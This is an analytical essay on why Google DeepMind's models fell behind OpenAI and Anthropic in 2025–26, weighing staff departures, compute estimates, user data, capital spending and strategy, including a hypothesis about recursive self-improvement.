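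Money is the simplest explanation. People who joined OpenAI or Anthropic before the company went public could hope to become very rich, and one DeepMind employee described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". According to Zeki, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Another 21% went to Meta, which has been public since 2012 but made very large offers. Google responded with retention bonuses and extra shares for some staff. Pay is a less convincing explanation for Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years and can hardly have needed the money.

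The Pentagon contract gave some Google employees a separate reason to leave. In April 2026 Google agreed that the US Defense Department could use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over it. Axios's sources said the contract often came up in exit interviews, though Google disputes that large numbers of people left because of it. OpenAI signed a similar deal and Anthropic refused, so people who objected should have preferred Anthropic. That fits Zeki's figures, but the contract can't explain why Shazeer chose OpenAI, or why DeepMind's engineers were already moving to Anthropic in large numbers a year earlier.

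The best evidence that bureaucracy drove people out of Google comes from Shazeer's earlier departure, in 2021. According to Kahn, people believe he wrote an anonymous memo before leaving, which called Google too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to succeed in AI. There is less evidence that bureaucracy drove him out in 2026, when he joined a company that had reorganised itself about five times that year. Dean's move to a tiny start-up fits the bureaucracy explanation better. GeekWire reports that in a speech to graduates before he left, he praised software as a field where "small groups of people" can have an enormous impact. Pichai said only that Dean wanted to try something new.

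Other researchers had lost the kind of work they came for. A former DeepMind engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and was then asked to build products. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's hiring got worse around the time it made publishing harder. But competition also increased. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki tracked across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, and Anthropic and the French lab Mistral had gained most. DeepMind would have lost some of that share even with no limits on publishing.

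Frustration at being behind also came up repeatedly, but it can't have started the slump, because Google had to fall behind first.

### The chips each lab can use

Google owns far more compute than any other AI developer. At the end of 2025, its chips had the computing power of about five million Nvidia H100 processors, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the chips they used. If owning chips determined which companies lead, Google would have led throughout, with Amazon and Microsoft close behind.

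A fairer comparison counts the chips each lab can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates these totals for the end of 2025, again in H100 equivalents. The estimates include chips that run models for customers as well as those used for research and training.

| Lab | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
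| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

DeepMind's range is wide because Google doesn't say how much compute DeepMind gets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the estimate. Google had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents up and running, and used half of them for Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research took up 35% of Cloud's half, mostly to run Gemini for businesses, and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share of the total is therefore

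0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%,

though it could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

Epoch AI thinks DeepMind had about a million H100 equivalents for research and training alone, and OpenAI about 900,000. Spending was also similar. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that consists mainly of shared AI research, and probably got more computing for each dollar because it makes its own chips. SemiAnalysis, whose writers accused Google of lacking conviction, estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. That would be nearly 1.4 million H100 equivalents, well above OpenAI's research total.

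So Google's researchers probably weren't short of chips compared with their rivals at the end of 2025, however many they gave up to Google Cloud. Individual projects could still have been short of chips. Epoch AI also has no comparable figures for the summer of 2026, when the shortage was worse and OpenAI was spending about three times as much on compute as the year before.

Compute explains quite well which labs are in the leading group. The three labs with the most compute at the end of 2025 were also the three with the best models in December 2026. Compute explains their order less well. Anthropic held first place for most of the summer of 2026, although it had started the year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. In August, Meta and SpaceXAI were both ahead of Google on the Intelligence Index, despite having started the year with less compute than DeepMind.

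This isn't very surprising, because the gaps in compute between the top three labs are small compared with how fast all three are growing. DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a lab adds a third in about two and a half months. The record on Epoch AI's capability scale has passed between labs every three and a half months on average, so a well-timed release could easily outweigh DeepMind's advantage. Anthropic's compute was also growing fastest, rising almost sixfold during 2025, compared with less than fourfold at DeepMind.

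The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable than it looks. It relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centres, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Epoch AI suggests several reasons why the two ratios differ, including cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year. If spending is a better guide than the memo, Anthropic took the lead with less than half of OpenAI's computing power, and computing power explains even less of the ranking among the leading companies.

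Culture could still explain some of the differences between labs that computing power doesn't. Two labs with a million chips each will get different results if one chooses better experiments, abandons failures sooner or wastes less time on arguments. But luck and the quality of their training data also contribute to the difference.

### Learning from users

Some people think the leading labs are ahead in coding because so many programmers use their tools. When an AI agent fixes a bug, the new code passes or fails its tests, and the programmer keeps or undoes the change. A lab can train its next model on the successes and study the failures to see what the model should practise. A better model attracts more programmers, who provide more data. If this loop is strong, a lab that starts late will keep falling further behind.

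Google has many users, but most of them chat with Gemini rather than code with it. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) quotes Pichai as saying in October that the Gemini app had reached a billion users. A lab learns less about coding from conversations, because most users can't tell whether a long answer is correct. But they can say whether they like it, and this fits Google's record up to 2025 rather well. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in LMArena's user vote while Google was neglecting agentic coding.

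Google caught up on one test of coding agents without first winning over programmers, so the loop was evidently not strong enough to keep it out. In July, no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had 10 million users, according to a Bloomberg figure that Alberto cites. Four months later, Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents.

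More data may also stop helping after a point. Suppose that one in a hundred of Codex's 10 million users produces one useful example a day. OpenAI would collect more than 36 million examples a year, and a rival with a tenth as many users would collect 3.6 million, which might be enough. Labs can also write practice tasks, and Google can learn from its own tens of thousands of programmers. AI companies usually promise business customers not to train on their code without permission, so the most valuable sessions may not be available.

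Data could still explain part of what happened to Gemini 3.5 Pro, since new training data did not fix the model's coding. Google may have lacked good examples, or had them and used them badly. Outsiders can't tell which, because the labs publish so little about their training data.

### Money raised and spent

In October the four largest American builders of data centres expected to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

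| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Best own model on the Intelligence Index in December |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Outside the top ten |
| Google | $195–205 billion | In the top ten |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Outside the top ten |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Outside the top ten |

Capital spending does not decide the order, since Amazon spends the most but does not lead. Google's spending also rose in every quarter of 2026, including the two in which its models fell behind. But capital spending is a poor measure of effort on frontier models, because these companies also build data centres for customers and for their older businesses.

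The independent labs have raised less money, but still a great deal. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic had therefore used a net $10 billion of investors' money to reach the front, about what Alphabet spent on buildings and equipment every eighteen days in the third quarter.

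That comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because Anthropic also spent its customers' payments and rents chips that Amazon and Google paid to build. Even so, Google was not short of money. Its parent company made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua, more than twice what OpenAI spent on research and development in all of 2025.

Money explains who drops out better than it explains who leads. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all stopped competing when they could no longer pay for the next model. Among companies that can pay for it, having more money seems to matter less than how they use it. Investors also tend to fund companies that have already had some success. Anthropic, for example, raised most of its money after its models had begun to sell. Money can't explain OpenAI's early lead over Google, because the computing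 for GPT-3, including preliminary experiments, probably cost tens of millions of dollars, which Google could easily have afforded.

Investors could still limit what Google does next. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion of the future spending that five companies have committed to. Rijo calculates that Alphabet had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan for the year. At the end of October, worries about AI spending helped to wipe about $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). If shareholders force Google to cut spending, its research budget may suffer, but that hadn't happened when Gemini 3.5 Pro failed.

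### Search and chat before coding

Strategy explains the timing of Google's slump better than talent, compute, data or money does. DeepMind staff told Axios and Nolan that in 2025 Google concentrated on defending search and competing with ChatGPT while its rivals worked on coding agents. If that is right, Google should have done well in search and chat, fallen behind in coding, and recovered some months after it changed its priorities, and all three happened. Search revenue grew 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Pichai said queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Gemini was poor at coding until the summer of 2026, then improved sharply after a push that Google had started by April.

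Google's choice was also more reasonable in 2025 than it looks now. Coding tools seemed to be products for programmers, a much smaller market than search users. Then Anthropic built Cowork, an assistant for ordinary office tasks, on the technology behind Claude Code, and OpenAI made its coding technology part of a general app. Being weak at coding now meant being weak at almost everything businesses wanted agents to do. A company with very good habits could have made the same bad forecast as Google.

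Google also has less need to lead. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without it because it also has chips, a cloud business and popular products. Google might sensibly accept second or third place in coding while it protects a business worth $63 billion a quarter.

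Strategy is too easy to use as an explanation afterwards, because any weakness can be described as a choice. Plans or chip budgets from early 2025 could show that Google chose to neglect coding, but so far the only evidence is the memories of a few anonymous employees. Strategy also doesn't explain why Google took so long to change course, since Anthropic's success with programmers was public knowledge well before April 2026. If people inside DeepMind noticed early but couldn't get their leaders to act, the delay was an organisational problem that followed a strategic mistake.

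OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2025 when it spread itself across video, shopping and a web browser. Both companies realised what they were missing only after a rival succeeded, so the problem isn't limited to incumbents.

### Did Google leave the race on purpose?

In July 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto Romero proposed a more radical version of the strategic explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic believe that coding agents will soon automate much of AI research, so that each model helps to build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. On Romero's account, Hassabis thought this was at best a detour on the way to human-level AI, and steered Google towards world models, which learn to simulate how the physical world behaves. Romero argued that Google was behind because it had stopped competing with its rivals to automate AI research.

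Romero called this "informed speculation" and warned that no Google executive would confirm it. Some evidence supports him. Google has released a generator of interactive virtual worlds, and Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining specialists in robotics and in AI that controls physical machines while the share working on language models fell. Google could also use its existing profits to fund years of research into an approach that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't afford to wait for.

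But Google started a coding push that spring, which companies that have withdrawn from a race don't usually do, and Brin was reportedly steering resources towards AI that improves itself. Hassabis had also left much of Gemini's management to his deputies, so his opinion of coding agents may not have decided what Gemini's engineers did. By November Google had one of the best coding models in the world.

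Google's coding push and the training of Gemini 4 both began before Hassabis gave up daily control in August, so the dates don't support the idea that Google changed its mind because he stepped back. A weaker version of the hypothesis may still be right. Hassabis could have cared somewhat less about coding agents than Altman and Amodei did, and a modest difference in leaders' enthusiasm can affect how quickly a large lab reacts.

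Romero also claimed that firms left out of the first stage of self-improvement in 2026 were "out of the game". He quoted Anthropic's April 2023 prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Yet he thought it would be a serious mistake to dismiss Google, because its different approach might prove right.

A simple example shows why a small lead might grow. Suppose a lab needs six months to build its next model, and each model cuts the time needed for the one after by 20%. A rival starts three months later and improves in the same way. Nine months after the leader starts, each lab has finished one model. After twenty and a half months, the leader has finished five and the rival three. The rival is still three months behind, but each lab now makes more progress in three months. The gap would be smaller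 if the rival could copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or buy its tools.

Meta came within four points of the leader in September, and Google briefly regained first place in late October. These results don't fit the claim that catching up had become impossible. If the leaders had already been pulling away as quickly as in the example, neither company should have caught up that far.

It is too early to reject Anthropic's prediction. Google had the leading model in November 2025 and again in February 2026, so it may be one of the companies the prediction describes. The "subsequent cycles" have hardly begun. Anthropic still takes the idea seriously. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as saying that its central plan is to "close the loop" of self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. If the loop closes in 2027, being a few months late will do a company much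 more harm than it did in 2026, and how quickly it makes decisions will matter more too.

### Causes that affect one another

None of these explanations is fully separate from culture. A slow, cautious company may drive away its best researchers, and its models then get worse for lack of talent. Leaders with little conviction may buy too few chips. A powerful search division may persuade the rest of the company that defending search is the right strategy. An outsider would see the shortage of talent or chips, or the bad strategy, but could miss the culture behind it.

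Poor results can also damage a company's culture. Some of the exhausted and frustrated staff who spoke to reporters said falling behind was one reason they felt that way. So a failed model could cause low morale, departures and quarrels over blame, even in a company that had been healthy before.

Comparing labs with the same resources doesn't isolate the effect of culture. Suppose a bad culture lowers a lab's score on the Intelligence Index by ten points, six because good people leave and four because those who remain work less well together. Someone who compares labs with equally good researchers will find a difference of only four points and underestimate the effect of culture. Now suppose that culture has no effect, but an unlucky training run lowers one lab's score by ten points and makes its staff miserable. Someone who surveys staff at several labs afterwards will find that the unhappy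 lab is ten points behind, and may blame its culture for the whole gap.

Dates would help separate these cases. If DeepMind surveys its staff regularly, the results from before Gemini 3.5 Pro failed would show whether people were complaining about bureaucracy while Google was still winning. Resignations by month and team would show whether the coding group lost people before or after its models fell behind. Zeki's published figures can't show which came first, because they only compare 2023 with 2026.

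Google's internal records of chip use would help even more. They would show how many chips went to coding each month in 2025, who asked for more and how long a decision took. If nobody asked, coding was probably neglected because of a bad forecast. If several people asked and their requests spent months passing between managers, the cause was friction. The same records could show how much a model improved for each unit of compute. If a lab had the chips but learned less from each experiment than other labs, the problem would be its people, methods or organisation rather than its budget.

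Outsiders will be able to test whether people left DeepMind mainly to own shares in a company before it went public. Anthropic went public in November 2026, while OpenAI has probably delayed its offering until 2027. If shares were the main reason, fewer people should now leave DeepMind for Anthropic, and OpenAI should become relatively more attractive until it goes public too. If Anthropic remains just as popular, researchers were probably leaving for some other reason, such as the work itself or how Google is run.
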